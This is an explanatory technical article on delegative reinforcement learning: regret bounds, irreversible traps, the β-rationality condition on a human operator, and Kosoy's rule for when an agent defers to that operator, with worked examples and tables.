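# Delegating Decisions to a Human Operator of Uncertain Rationality: Regret Bounds and Growth Conditions

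## Regret, planning horizons and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting, observing the results and collecting rewards. Such an agent usually starts out ignorant of its surroundings, and it may not know what its designers want. One remedy is to let it hand some decisions to a human operator, who knows more than the agent but does not always choose well. The theory of delegation studies when the agent should do this and how much value it loses in total through its own ignorance and the operator's mistakes. Its results are regret bounds, which are proven limits on the gap between what the agent achieves and what a fully informed agent would have achieved. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has supported, developed much of the theory. In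 2017 she proved that the gap approaches zero as the agent's planning horizon lengthens, provided that the operator's reliability increases fast enough with the horizon.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

The agent and its environment interact in rounds, numbered from 0. In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite list, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent observes that state and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In the simplest kind of environment, a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, perhaps with some randomness. A policy gives the probability of each action for every history the agent might have observed. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy, since it makes later actions depend on earlier observations.

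Rewards continue forever, so a convention is needed for combining them into a single number. The usual choice is geometric discounting, which gives a reward on round n the weight e^(-n/t), where t is the horizon. With t = 1,000, a reward on round 1,000 counts for about 37 per cent of a reward now, and a reward on round 5,000 for less than 1 per cent. The weights add up to roughly t, the same total as if the first t rounds counted fully and later rounds not at all. Many papers instead write the weight as γ^n, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. The two conventions match when 1 − γ is about 1/t, so a horizon of 1,000 corresponds to a γ of about 0.999. The utility of a history is the weighted sum of its rewards divided by the sum of the weights, which is an average between 0 and 1.

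### Regret on two scales

The regret of a policy in a given environment is the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the expected utility of the policy itself. The best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment from the first round would choose. If its expected utility is 0.98 and the agent's is 0.93, the agent's regret is 0.05. Kosoy (2019) defines regret this way in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Under this definition, misfortune that no policy could have avoided adds no regret.

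On this scale regret lies between 0 and 1, and 0.05 is the same loss as giving up a full reward on one round in twenty. Online learning, the branch of theory that scores an algorithm while it is still learning, usually adds up the lost rewards instead of averaging them. Since the weights sum to about t, multiplying the average by t gives the total. A regret of 0.05 at a horizon of 1,000 is a loss of about 50 full rewards. A regret that shrinks like t^(-1/3) becomes a total of t × t^(-1/3) = t^(2/3). This total rises with the horizon, but more slowly than the horizon does, so the lost share falls towards zero. Theorists call such regret sublinear.

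| Horizon t | Regret as a share, t^(-1/3) | The same regret as a total, t^(2/3) | For comparison, t^0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 15,849 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,995,262 |

Both scales are common, sometimes within one paper. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) states the aim of "no-regret" learning as an average loss per step that goes to 0 and, equivalently, as a cumulative loss that grows more slowly than the number of steps. Kosoy (2019) writes her bound once as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and once as (1 − γ)^(-3/4), which are t^(-1/4) and t^(3/4) in terms of the horizon t.

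The symbols O and ω describe how fast a quantity grows. A quantity is O(t^(2/3)) if it stays below some fixed multiple of t^(2/3) once t is large. For example, 3t^(2/3) + 40 is O(t^(2/3)) because it never exceeds 4t^(2/3) from t = 1,000 onwards. A quantity is ω(t^(2/3)) if its ratio to t^(2/3) grows without limit. The last column of the table, t^0.7, meets this condition slowly, with a ratio of 1.26 at a thousand, 1.58 at a million and 2.00 at a billion. Fifty times t^(2/3) does not meet it, because its ratio stays at 50, yet t^0.7 overtakes it only when t is near 10^51. Because the notation omits constants, a bound with an enormous constant can be useless at any practical horizon.

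A "regret bound" is an upper bound unless stated otherwise. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an explanation for non-specialists, points out that a lower bound on regret, by contrast, caps the score that the agent can reach.

The agent is allowed to know t in advance and adapt to it, for example by exploring for longer when the horizon is long. It therefore follows a horizon-dependent policy, which is a family with one policy for each t. A set of environments is a learnable class if a single horizon-dependent policy has regret, on the scale from 0 to 1, that tends to 0 in every member of the set as t grows. A set with one member is always learnable, because the agent can follow the optimal policy for that environment, but a set with even two members may not be.

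### Two environments that no algorithm can master

Kosoy's 2019 paper opens with such a pair of environments. In the first, the agent starts in state s1 and earns 1 on every round for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s2, where it stays and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment swaps the actions, so the agent earns 1 on every round for as long as it takes b, and taking a even once leaves it earning 0 forever.

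The best policy has utility 1 in both environments. Before its first move, an algorithm has no observations that could tell them apart, so it must choose a with the same probability p in both, and b with probability 1 − p. This move is ruinous with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. Ruin on the first round loses almost all the utility, so the regret is at least about 1 − p in the first environment and at least about p in the second. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least about a half, for every p and every horizon. The total loss over a horizon of t is then at least about t/2, or 500 full rewards when t is 1,000. This is linear regret, so the pair is not a learnable class.

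More computing power would not help, because the argument applies to any rule that yields a first move. Adding a third action, waiting, which earns 0 and changes nothing, would not help either. Waiting reveals nothing about a and b, so when the agent stops waiting it faces the same gamble and has missed the rewards it could have earned. An agent that never risks an untried action earns nothing in either environment. Prior beliefs help only to the extent that they are true. An agent that gives the first environment a probability of 90 per cent will take a, and its regret is then 0 in the first environment and about 1 in the second.

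In a milder pair, the wrong action earns 0 for one round and leaves the agent where it was. The agent can try each action once, see which earned 1, and stick to it. It loses at most one reward, so its regret is at most about 1/t and the pair is learnable. Problems like this, where actions don't change any state, are called multi-armed bandits, and well-known algorithms achieve sublinear regret on them.

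The difference comes from s2, which is a trap. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces a linear lower bound on regret once the agent reaches it. If an agent loses 200 full rewards before recovering from an error, it loses about a fifth of the utility at a horizon of 1,000 but only 0.02 per cent at a horizon of a million. In a trap, it loses a fixed share however long the horizon. An agent stuck at 0.9 when 1 was available is also in a trap, even though it loses only a tenth. Plaut and colleagues call the underlying dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can neither neglect nor risk an untried action that might lead to paradise or to disaster.

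### Assuming the difficulty away

There are still many regret bounds for reinforcement learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most of the algorithms with such bounds essentially try every possible behaviour, assuming that every mistake is recoverable. That assumption usually takes one of two forms.

Some authors assume an environment without traps. A common version is the communicating Markov decision process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it loses no more from a wrong move than the reward it misses while getting back. This assumption is harmless for a program that plays backgammon against itself.

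Others divide time into episodes. In the simple version, the world returns to its initial state at the end of each episode, so a trap affects at most the remainder of one episode. Another version does not reset the world. It compares the agent in each episode with a policy that starts from the state the agent's earlier actions led to and acts optimally during that episode. Suppose the agent took b in the first environment and episodes last 100 rounds. The agent loses up to 100 rewards in the first episode. From the second episode on, the optimal policy also starts in s2 and also earns 0, so the agent's regret is 0 in every later episode and its performance counts as perfect. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues class a related criterion, asymptotic optimality, with this approach because it also counts an agent already in Hell as successful.

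Both assumptions are mathematically sound, but they permit an agent to walk into traps. An agent that must not miss a better action has to keep trying actions, and Kosoy notes that algorithms built for sublinear regret in the episodic sense, over sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, suppose an agent in the first environment has come to prefer a, but explores in a standard way by picking an action at random on one round in a hundred. It then takes b about once in 200 rounds, so its chance of lasting 1,000 rounds is 0.995^1000, which is less than 1 per cent.

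Kosoy gives spaceship control, surgery and rescue as examples of work where this is unacceptable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues mention the self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. An agent can make fatal errors harmlessly in a simulator, but this practice helps only so far as the simulator matches the world, and a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not contain.

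### Asking a human

The difficulty disappears if someone tells the agent which of the two environments it is in. Kosoy argues that the agent must have prior knowledge, and that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can perform, so the problem is getting it into the machine. Designers can write it down, and in some of the work that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues review, the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe, or has one policy that it knows to be safe. But much of what a surgeon knows is partly intuitive and hard to formalise, so it is attractive to keep the surgeon available and let the agent ask.

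Learners that ask a teacher for help existed before the theory about them. Researchers usually trace them to Clouse's 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, though later authors generally cite a 1997 technical report with the same title and call the setting "ask for help". García and Fernández describe Clouse's method in their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. When the learner asks, the teacher names the action they would take in the current state. The learner performs that action as if it had chosen it itself, and uses the resulting reward to update its policy as usual.

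Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. Under the first, the learner asks on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. Under the second, it asks when its highest and lowest Q-values (its running estimates of the long-term reward from each action) are close together, which Clouse took as a sign that it does not know what to do. García and Fernández object that this rule breaks down in mazes, where the states are so well connected that the true values of the actions are also close. Close estimates there are a poor measure of the learner's confidence. A further objection is that when all actions are worth much the same, the choice hardly matters and the question is wasted, while a learner whose estimates are far apart and wrong will not ask at all. A good rule has to account for both what the agent does not know and how much harm a mistake would do.

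Kosoy's 2019 paper proves a regret bound for this kind of setting, assuming the operator avoids traps and is at least occasionally right. She knew of no earlier one. The two-environment example shows why such a bound is possible. The agent delegates the first round, observes which action the operator takes, and repeats that action forever. If the operator never errs, regret is 0 in both environments.

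Suppose instead that the operator takes the fatal action one time in a thousand. The expected loss from a single question is then 0.001 of the utility, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. But this loss is the same at every horizon, so the regret does not tend to 0, and an agent that asked in each of 1,000 rounds would have about a 63 per cent chance of ending up in the trap. For the regret to vanish, the operator's fatal errors must become rarer as the horizon lengthens. This is the reason for the growth condition on the operator's rationality parameter, which sets how sharply the probability of a choice falls as the loss from it increases.

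All of this assumes that the agent can observe its reward. If only the operator knows the goal, the agent can also use the operator's choices to infer it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then has a reason to ask the operator even in an environment without traps.

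## The delegation protocol and the measure of an operator's rationality

Kosoy's 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with the harder case, in which the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and the operator knows both. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a record of a person's actions. Here the agent decides when to see another example, and each example affects the agent's environment, because the operator acts in it too.

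### One round

On each round the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it acts, the operator does nothing and the agent observes what happens next. If it delegates, the operator looks at the history so far and must choose one of the same ordinary actions; the operator can't hand the decision back. The environment responds exactly as it would have if the agent had chosen that action, and the agent observes both the operator's choice and the result.

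The reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. These numbers determine the agent's utility, but the agent doesn't see them on either kind of round. In the 2019 version, by contrast, the agent receives a reward on every round. A cleaning robot that sees no reward can discover by itself that a vase breaks when it falls, but its only evidence about whether anybody minds is the operator's choices.

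To use this evidence, the agent needs some idea of how the operator's behaviour relates to the goal, so each of its hypotheses is a joint guess about the environment, the reward and the operator's way of choosing. The next observation may depend on the entire history, so the environment need not be a Markov decision process, and the agent may never face the same situation twice. Kosoy remarks that virtually all the earlier research she could find on similar settings dealt with Markov decision processes.

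Delegating carries no penalty in itself, although Kosoy notes that the theorem extends easily to a penalty for each delegation. The operator can take only the ordinary actions, so a fully informed agent could achieve alone anything that delegating achieves. Regret is therefore measured against a fully informed agent that never delegates, and any value lost through the operator's mistakes counts as the agent's regret.

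### The value lost by one action

To say how good an operator is, Kosoy needs a price for each mistake. Let V be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve from the present history onwards, again as a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1. Let Q(a) be the same quantity for a policy that takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards:

Q(a) = (1 − e^(-1/t)) × present reward + e^(-1/t) × expected V after taking a

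The loss of action a is L(a) = V − Q(a). It is 0 for a best action and positive for every other.

The factor 1 − e^(-1/t) is close to 1/t, so a single round makes up about a thousandth of the value at a horizon of 1,000. An action that forfeits one full reward but does no lasting harm therefore has a loss of about 1/t, which shrinks as the horizon lengthens. An action that reduces every future reward from 1 to 0 has a loss close to 1 at every long horizon.

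### Capping the bad choices

According to Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning is the softmax or Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βQ(a)). For a given β, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another, a person with β = 10 takes it about 2.7 (that is, e) times as often. A large β corresponds to choices that are consistently in line with value, and a β near zero to nearly random ones (*Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, 2026).

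Kosoy's condition is looser. Write α(a) for the probability that the operator takes action a, and max α for the probability of the operator's most likely action. The operator is β-rational if, in every history and for every action,

α(a) ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)] · max α

Since Q(a) − V is minus the loss, the right-hand side equals e^(-βL(a)) · max α. A softmax operator satisfies the condition with equality. Other operators can satisfy it too, because it sets a maximum but no minimum on how often the operator takes a bad action, and it doesn't restrict how the operator divides probability among equally good actions.

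Suppose three actions have losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. With β = 10, the operator may take the second at most 0.37 times as often as the most likely action, and the third at most 0.05 times as often. The table lists five possible operators and the largest β for which each meets the condition.

| Operator | Loss 0 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.3 | Largest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 10 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 10 |
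| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 0% | no limit |
| Makes only the small error | 75% | 25% | 0% | 11.0 |
| Makes only the large error | 90% | 0% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Slightly prefers the wrong action | 49% | 51% | 0% | none |

The third operator errs more often than the fourth but scores higher, because the errors lose less value. The history in which an operator does worst determines the operator's β for the whole environment. One serious weakness can therefore give a low β to a person who is excellent everywhere else.

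An operator who meets the condition for one β also meets it for every smaller β, because losses are never negative and lowering β can only raise the caps. "β-rational" therefore describes a minimum standard, and a designer who assumes β = 5 is still right if the true value is 11. At β = 0, every cap would equal max α and every operator would meet the condition. Under the softmax rule, by contrast, β = 0 describes an operator who picks uniformly at random.

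The last row fails for every positive β. The operator's most likely action has probability max α, so for that action, dividing both sides of the inequality by max α leaves 1 ≤ e^(-βL), which is true only if L is 0. The operator's most likely action must therefore be exactly optimal in every history. An operator who prefers the wrong action by 51 to 49 fails this condition even if that action loses only a millionth of the value. With the percentages reversed, the operator would be β-rational for β up to 0.4 at a loss of 0.1, and for much larger β at a smaller loss.

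So β measures how much an operator's choices scatter around the right one, and the definition excludes people with a systematic bias. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy similarly says that delegative inverse reinforcement learning requires the best action to be the one the user is most likely to take. Her later note *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* relaxes this requirement a little. It derives an implied loss from the operator's choice frequencies and requires only that the total implied loss over a run not fall short of the true total as the horizon grows. This allows a bias whose total loss vanishes, but not one that keeps losing a fixed share of the value.

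The condition also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Pitis derives the softmax rule from axioms about how an agent ought to choose, and warns that the central axiom fails when some actions are redundant or very similar. Kosoy's inequality has a related weakness. Suppose the operator takes the right road 70 per cent of the time and a worse one 30 per cent of the time. If the list has one entry for each road, the operator is β-rational for some β. Now suppose the operator drives exactly as before, using the right road's three lanes equally, but the list has a separate entry for each of those lanes. Each lane has a probability of about 23 per cent, so the worse road becomes the most likely action and the operator is no longer β-rational for any β.

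### Why β can grow with the horizon

The theorem requires β(t) to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon, not the round number, so the operator doesn't have to improve with practice. In a run with a horizon of 1,000, the same β applies on round 0 and on round 5,000. The growth condition applies across separate runs with longer and longer horizons, each with an operator who meets the standard for that horizon from the start. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well while a predictor watches. They regard the usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour as a big limitation in such cases. Kosoy's definition doesn't cover a beginner whose most likely action is at first the wrong one.

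A longer plan requires a more rational operator partly because of the units in which β is measured. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that behaviour under the softmax rule does not separately identify the scale of the rewards and the amount of randomness. Dividing all the values by ten and multiplying β by ten leaves every choice probability the same. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to a scale of value, and Kosoy's scale changes with the horizon, since one full reward counts for about 1/t.

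Kosoy gives the example of an environment where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. If actions also have no lasting effects, and the operator applies a softmax with a constant parameter c to the next reward, then an action that earns Δ less than the best one is e^(-cΔ) times as likely to be chosen. Its loss on the normalised scale is about Δ/t. Since e^(-cΔ) = e^(-(ct)(Δ/t)), the operator has a β of about ct. With c = 2, the operator chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 about 7.4 times as often as the reverse. This gives a β of about 2,000 at a horizon of 1,000 and about 2,000,000 at a horizon of a million, although the person behaves the same way in both cases.

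Since t grows faster than t^(2/3), such an operator is more rational than the theorem requires. The operator's sensitivity to a single reward may even decline with the horizon, as long as it falls more slowly than t^(-1/3).

This explanation works for mistakes that waste a round or two, but not for traps, where the loss stays near 1 and the operator's errors really must become rarer. An operator who takes a fatal action one time in a thousand has a β of at most about ln(1,000), or 6.9, at every horizon. The growth condition requires very little of the operator in a trap-free environment, but where there are traps it requires a level of care that is hard to expect of a person who might press the wrong button.

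### Three actions, one of them fatal

Kosoy gave an example with both kinds of mistake in the discussion under her essay. The agent has three actions:

- Action 0 leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever.
- Action 1 earns 0 on this round and changes nothing.
- Action 2 earns 1 on this round and changes nothing.

The best policy is to take action 2 on every round, which gives a utility of 1. Action 0 has a loss of about 1, so its probability is at most about e^(-β) times that of the most likely action. Action 1 has a loss of about 1/t, so action 2 must be at least e^(β/t) times as likely as action 1. If β grows only slightly faster than t^(2/3), β/t shrinks almost as fast as t^(-1/3), so for large t action 1 can be almost as likely as action 2.

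The table uses β = t^0.7, which meets the growth condition. The last column gives the utility of an agent that delegates every round to the worst operator this β allows.

| Horizon t | β | Probability of action 0 | Action 2 relative to action 1 | Utility if always delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 126 | below 10^-54 | at least 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,849 | below 10^-6,883 | at least 1.016 | 0.504 |
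| 1,000,000,000 | 1,995,262 | below 10^-866,531 | at least 1.002 | 0.5005 |

The permitted operator almost never enters the trap but chooses between actions 1 and 2 with nearly equal probability. An agent that always delegates therefore earns a reward on little more than half the rounds and loses close to half the available value. Permanent delegation loses less with a better operator, but it still loses some value. For example, an operator who never takes action 0 and chooses between the other two by a softmax with c = 2 on the next reward takes action 2 about 88 per cent of the time, so the agent loses about 12 per cent of the value at every horizon.

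Kosoy makes a similar point in her 2019 paper, where the condition on the operator is weaker. In a multi-armed bandit no action is fatal, so even an operator who chooses at random can satisfy the condition. An agent that always delegates to this operator loses a constant share of the value unless all the actions give the same reward.

A learning agent does much better with the same operator. It counts the operator's choices over many delegated rounds until the slight excess of action 2 becomes clear, and from then on takes action 2 itself. The agent never sees a reward, so it learns which action is best only from the operator's choices. The utility of Kosoy's agent approaches 1 as the horizon grows, for any prior over a countable set of hypotheses that includes the true one, provided that the operator in each hypothesis is rational enough. If the operator slightly preferred action 1 instead,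 the agent would learn by the same procedure to take action 1 forever, which is why the definition has to exclude bias.

### One policy for each horizon

Kosoy calls a policy that depends on the horizon a "metapolicy". A metapolicy learns a set of hypotheses if its regret tends to 0 in each of them. In the delegation setting, each hypothesis includes an environment, a reward function and an operator.

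Kosoy compares this with sublinear regret in Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Leike fixes one policy in advance and adds up its undiscounted rewards over the first m rounds. Its regret is how far that total falls short of the most any policy could have earned in m rounds. A class of problems is learnable in Leike's sense if an algorithm guarantees that this regret grows more slowly than m. Theorists call such a guarantee "anytime" because the same policy must do well whatever the value of m.

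Sublinear regret and learnability differ even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an agent knows its environment completely and can either wait, earning 0, or cash in once. If it cashes in on round n, it earns 1 on each of the next n rounds and 0 after that. Over m rounds, the best plan is to cash in halfway and earn m/2. An agent that cashes in on round 500 does perfectly over 1,000 rounds, but over a million rounds it still earns 500 when it could have earned 500,000. Any later fixed round has the same problem over a long enough horizon, and an agent that never cashes in earns nothing. Every fixed policy therefore has linear regret here, while a horizon-dependent policy can have none because it can choose a different round for each horizon. Kosoy notes more generally that sublinear regret may be impossible in a single environment, even though the set containing only that environment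 is always learnable.

To obtain sublinear regret for one fixed policy, Leike and colleagues assume in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the environment is recoverable. They compare an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to some round with one that has behaved optimally, and require the difference in the value the two can still achieve to go to zero as the rounds pass. This excludes traps. With a fixed geometric discount, it also excludes many environments without traps, because the agent's horizon never grows, so a detour of a given length always loses the same share of the remaining value. Kosoy lets the horizon grow. The share lost to a recoverable mistake then shrinks automatically, and the operator has to deal with the irrecoverable ones.

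Kosoy's definition of learnability also supports the use of Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and maximise expected utility under it. She proves that if a countable set of hypotheses is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policy learns it for any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

Some horizon-dependent policy has regret tending to 0 in every hypothesis, so its average regret under the prior also tends to 0. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest possible average regret, so its average tends to 0 too. Because regret is never negative, the policy's regret in the true hypothesis is at most this average divided by the prior probability of the truth. If the average is 0.001 and the truth has a prior probability of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1. If the prior probability is one in a million, the same average gives no useful bound,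 and a longer horizon is needed to get one.

Kosoy also shows that a countable set of hypotheses is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. The agent lists the hypotheses and, at each horizon t, uses a policy that handles the first k. As t increases, k grows slowly enough to keep the regret on those k hypotheses small, and every hypothesis is eventually included. This construction requires a new policy for each t and does not determine how long the horizon must be before the policy covers the true hypothesis.

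### Must the operator eventually enter a trap?

A commenter on the essay objected that the theorem looks impossible. The agent avoids traps mainly by delegating to a soft maximiser, meaning an operator who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. Such an operator has a positive probability of taking any action that causes a finite loss, and traps cause a finite loss. The agent therefore enters a trap with positive probability, which seems to imply linear regret.

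Kosoy replied that the last step is valid only for an anytime guarantee. If a fixed policy enters a trap with probability p, its expected total loss is at least proportional to pt, which is linear in t. In her setting, the agent's and operator's policies both depend on the horizon, so the probability is a function p(t). If this probability tends to 0, then p(t) × t grows more slowly than t, and the normalised regret from traps vanishes. In the three-action example at a horizon of 1,000, even an agent that delegated each of the first 10,000 rounds would have less than a 10^-50 chance of entering the trap. Kosoy added that the exact form of discounting is not essential here, because the theorems work much the same if rewards stop counting after t rounds.

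The commenter also asked why an agent facing a possible disaster wouldn't ask on every round, however small the risk. An infinite loss would justify that, but utility in Kosoy's framework lies between 0 and 1, so even the worst trap can reduce it by at most 1. An agent can therefore accept some risk of a trap, provided that the risk shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Asking on every round also has a drawback, as the three-action example shows.

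Kosoy's reply is mathematically correct, but it avoids the difficulty only through an assumption about the operator. The trap probability falls because the theorem assumes that β grows, and the agent cannot make β grow. If the agent has to ask an operator whose fatal errors are equally common at every horizon, the commenter's conclusion holds.

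## The rule for when the agent asks, and what each answer teaches it

Even when the operator's β grows fast enough, an agent can lose much of the value by asking too rarely or too often. Kosoy's 2017 essay proves that an agent can avoid both mistakes by constructing a policy for a finite list of N hypotheses, and the result extends to countable lists.

### Five steps

The construction assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, that the operator in every hypothesis is β-rational for the same β, and that the horizon t is greater than N³.

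1. Before the first round, give every hypothesis a probability of 1/N.
2. After each round, multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. On a delegated round, the observation includes the operator's choice.
3. Set to 0 any probability that has fallen to t^(-1/3) or below, and rescale again.
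4. For each action, compute the expected loss, which is the average of V − Q over the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.
5. If the smallest expected loss is below ε = β^(-1) t^(-1/3), take that action. Otherwise delegate. Then go back to step 2.

The condition t > N³ keeps 1/N above the cut-off in step 3. Otherwise, that step would delete the whole list at the start. The horizon must therefore be above 216 for six hypotheses and above a billion for a thousand.

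The threshold ε is strict compared with the loss from asking. Delegating once to a β-rational operator loses at most a fixed multiple of 1/β on average, but the agent acts alone only if its own expected loss is below 1/(βt^(1/3)). Its loss per round must be smaller when it acts alone because it does so on far more rounds.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the three-action example, but now the agent doesn't know which action is fatal, which is idle (earning 0 and changing nothing) and which is rewarding. The roles can be assigned in six ways, so N is 6. Suppose the operator never takes the fatal action and takes the rewarding one 88 per cent of the time, which gives a β of 2t, and that only the operator's choices are informative. At a horizon of a million, the cut-off is 1 per cent and ε is 5 × 10^-9. One reward is worth about 10^-6 on this scale, so the agent acts alone only if it expects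 to lose less than 0.005 of a reward. The table follows a run in which the operator takes action 2 twice.

| Answers so far | Action 2 is rewarding | Action 2 is idle | Action 2 is fatal | Expected loss of action 2, in rewards | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | about 333,000 | Delegate |
| One | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 0.12 | Delegate |
| Two | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Take action 2 |

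After the second answer, the two hypotheses in which action 2 is idle have a probability of 0.9 per cent each, so the agent drops them. It still can't tell which of the other two actions is fatal, but it doesn't need to. The operator's first two choices agree in 79 per cent of runs, and the agent delegates 2.8 times on average.

In this example, the agent asks all its questions at the beginning. Kosoy notes that this is specific to the example, which has only one state outside the trap. In a richer environment, the agent may act alone for thousands of rounds and then reach a situation where its hypotheses disagree.

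### Only disagreement that matters

Whenever the agent delegates, its remaining hypotheses make different predictions about the operator's choice, so the answer is evidence for some of them over others. To see why, suppose they all made the same prediction. A β-rational operator's most likely action is always optimal, so the same action would be optimal under every hypothesis. Its expected loss would be 0, and the agent would take it without asking.

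This rule differs from asking whenever the hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that tries only to behave like a human demonstrator. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and queries with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and another gives them 60 and 40 per cent, the imitator takes the first action with probability 60 per cent, takes the second with probability 10 per cent, and queries with probability 30 per cent. It would do this even if the two actions were equally good ways to reach the same result, whereas Kosoy's agent would calculate an expected loss of 0 for both and pick one. However, the imitator doesn't need to estimate the value of any action or assume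 anything about the demonstrator's rationality.

### The least that an answer can teach

To limit the number of questions, Kosoy needs a minimum for the information in each answer. The usual measure of an agent's uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p ln p over its hypotheses. It is 0 when the agent is certain and ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely. The mutual information I between the true hypothesis and the operator's choice is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce this entropy. Writing |A| for the number of actions, Kosoy shows that on every delegated round

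I ≥ (1 − 1/e)² / (8|A|²) · β²ε²

The proof first rewrites I as a comparison between operators. Each hypothesis predicts choice probabilities, and averaging these over the agent's beliefs gives the choice probabilities of an "average operator". I equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the individual operators' choice probabilities from the average operator's. The rest of the proof must therefore show that this mean divergence is at least some minimum amount.

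Pinsker's inequality guarantees that this divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences in probability between the two distributions. Because this sum is squared, small differences carry very little information. It takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from a fair one, and about four times as many if it lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time.

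β-rationality doesn't limit an action's probability directly, only its ratio to the probability of the most likely action. So Kosoy next divides each operator's probabilities by the largest of them. Passing from probabilities to ratios costs a factor of at most 2|A|. Once squared and combined with the half from Pinsker's inequality, this gives the 8|A|² in the bound.

The average operator's most likely action has a ratio of 1. Under a single hypothesis, an action with loss L has a ratio of at most e^(-βL). If the mean of e^(-βL) over the hypotheses is clearly below 1 for every action, the individual operators can't all be close to the average operator.

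The size of this gap follows from the convexity of e^(-x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so e^(-x) ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/e)x. Setting x = βL and taking the mean gives E[e^(-βL)] ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/e)β E[L]. The agent delegates only if every action has an expected loss of at least ε, so the gap is at least (1 − 1/e)βε. Squaring this and dividing by 8|A|² gives the bound.

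The last step works only if βL is at most 1 under every hypothesis, which is why the proof needs the cut-off. Without it, a single very unlikely hypothesis with an enormous loss could account for the whole expected loss, and the operator would then almost certainly do what the agent already expected. Kosoy scales the losses down until their mean is exactly ε. This can only raise the exponentials, so the argument remains valid. Every remaining hypothesis has a probability above t^(-1/3) = βε, so its scaled loss cannot exceed ε/(βε) = 1/β.

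Since βε = t^(-1/3), β cancels out, and each answer is worth at least (1 − 1/e)²/(8|A|²) · t^(-2/3). A less rational operator gives noisier answers, but the agent's threshold for asking is also higher, so it asks only when more is at stake.

### A cap on the number of questions

The agent starts with an entropy of ln N. Each delegation lowers it by at least the minimum above on average, no other round raises it on average, and it can't fall below 0. Dividing the starting entropy by the minimum gives

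expected delegations ≤ 8|A|² ln N / (1 − 1/e)² · t^(2/3)

This cap covers the entire infinite run, not just the first t rounds. It applies to the average over the N hypotheses, so the expected number under any one of them may be up to N times larger. In the example with three actions and six hypotheses, the cap is about 323 · t^(2/3).

| Horizon t | Minimum information per answer, in nats | Cap on expected delegations | Cap as a share of t |
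|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 5.5 × 10^-7 | 3.2 million | 323% |
| 10^9 | 5.5 × 10^-9 | 323 million | 32% |
| 10^12 | 5.5 × 10^-11 | 32 billion | 3.2% |

At a horizon of a million, the cap on questions exceeds the horizon and is useless, although the agent in the example needs only about three questions. The first answer in the example removes 0.73 of the initial 1.79 nats of entropy, more than a million times the guaranteed minimum. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Because the cap must also cover operators whose behaviour barely differs between hypotheses, it is useful for very little beyond showing the rate of growth.

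*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) used a similar entropy budget for problems in which actions have no lasting effects, and Kosoy acknowledges the resemblance in her 2019 paper. The earlier budget is tighter in that it includes only the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. If a thousand hypotheses recommend only three actions between them, they count for at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. Kosoy's cap uses the full ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because it also includes uncertainty that doesn't affect what the agent should do.

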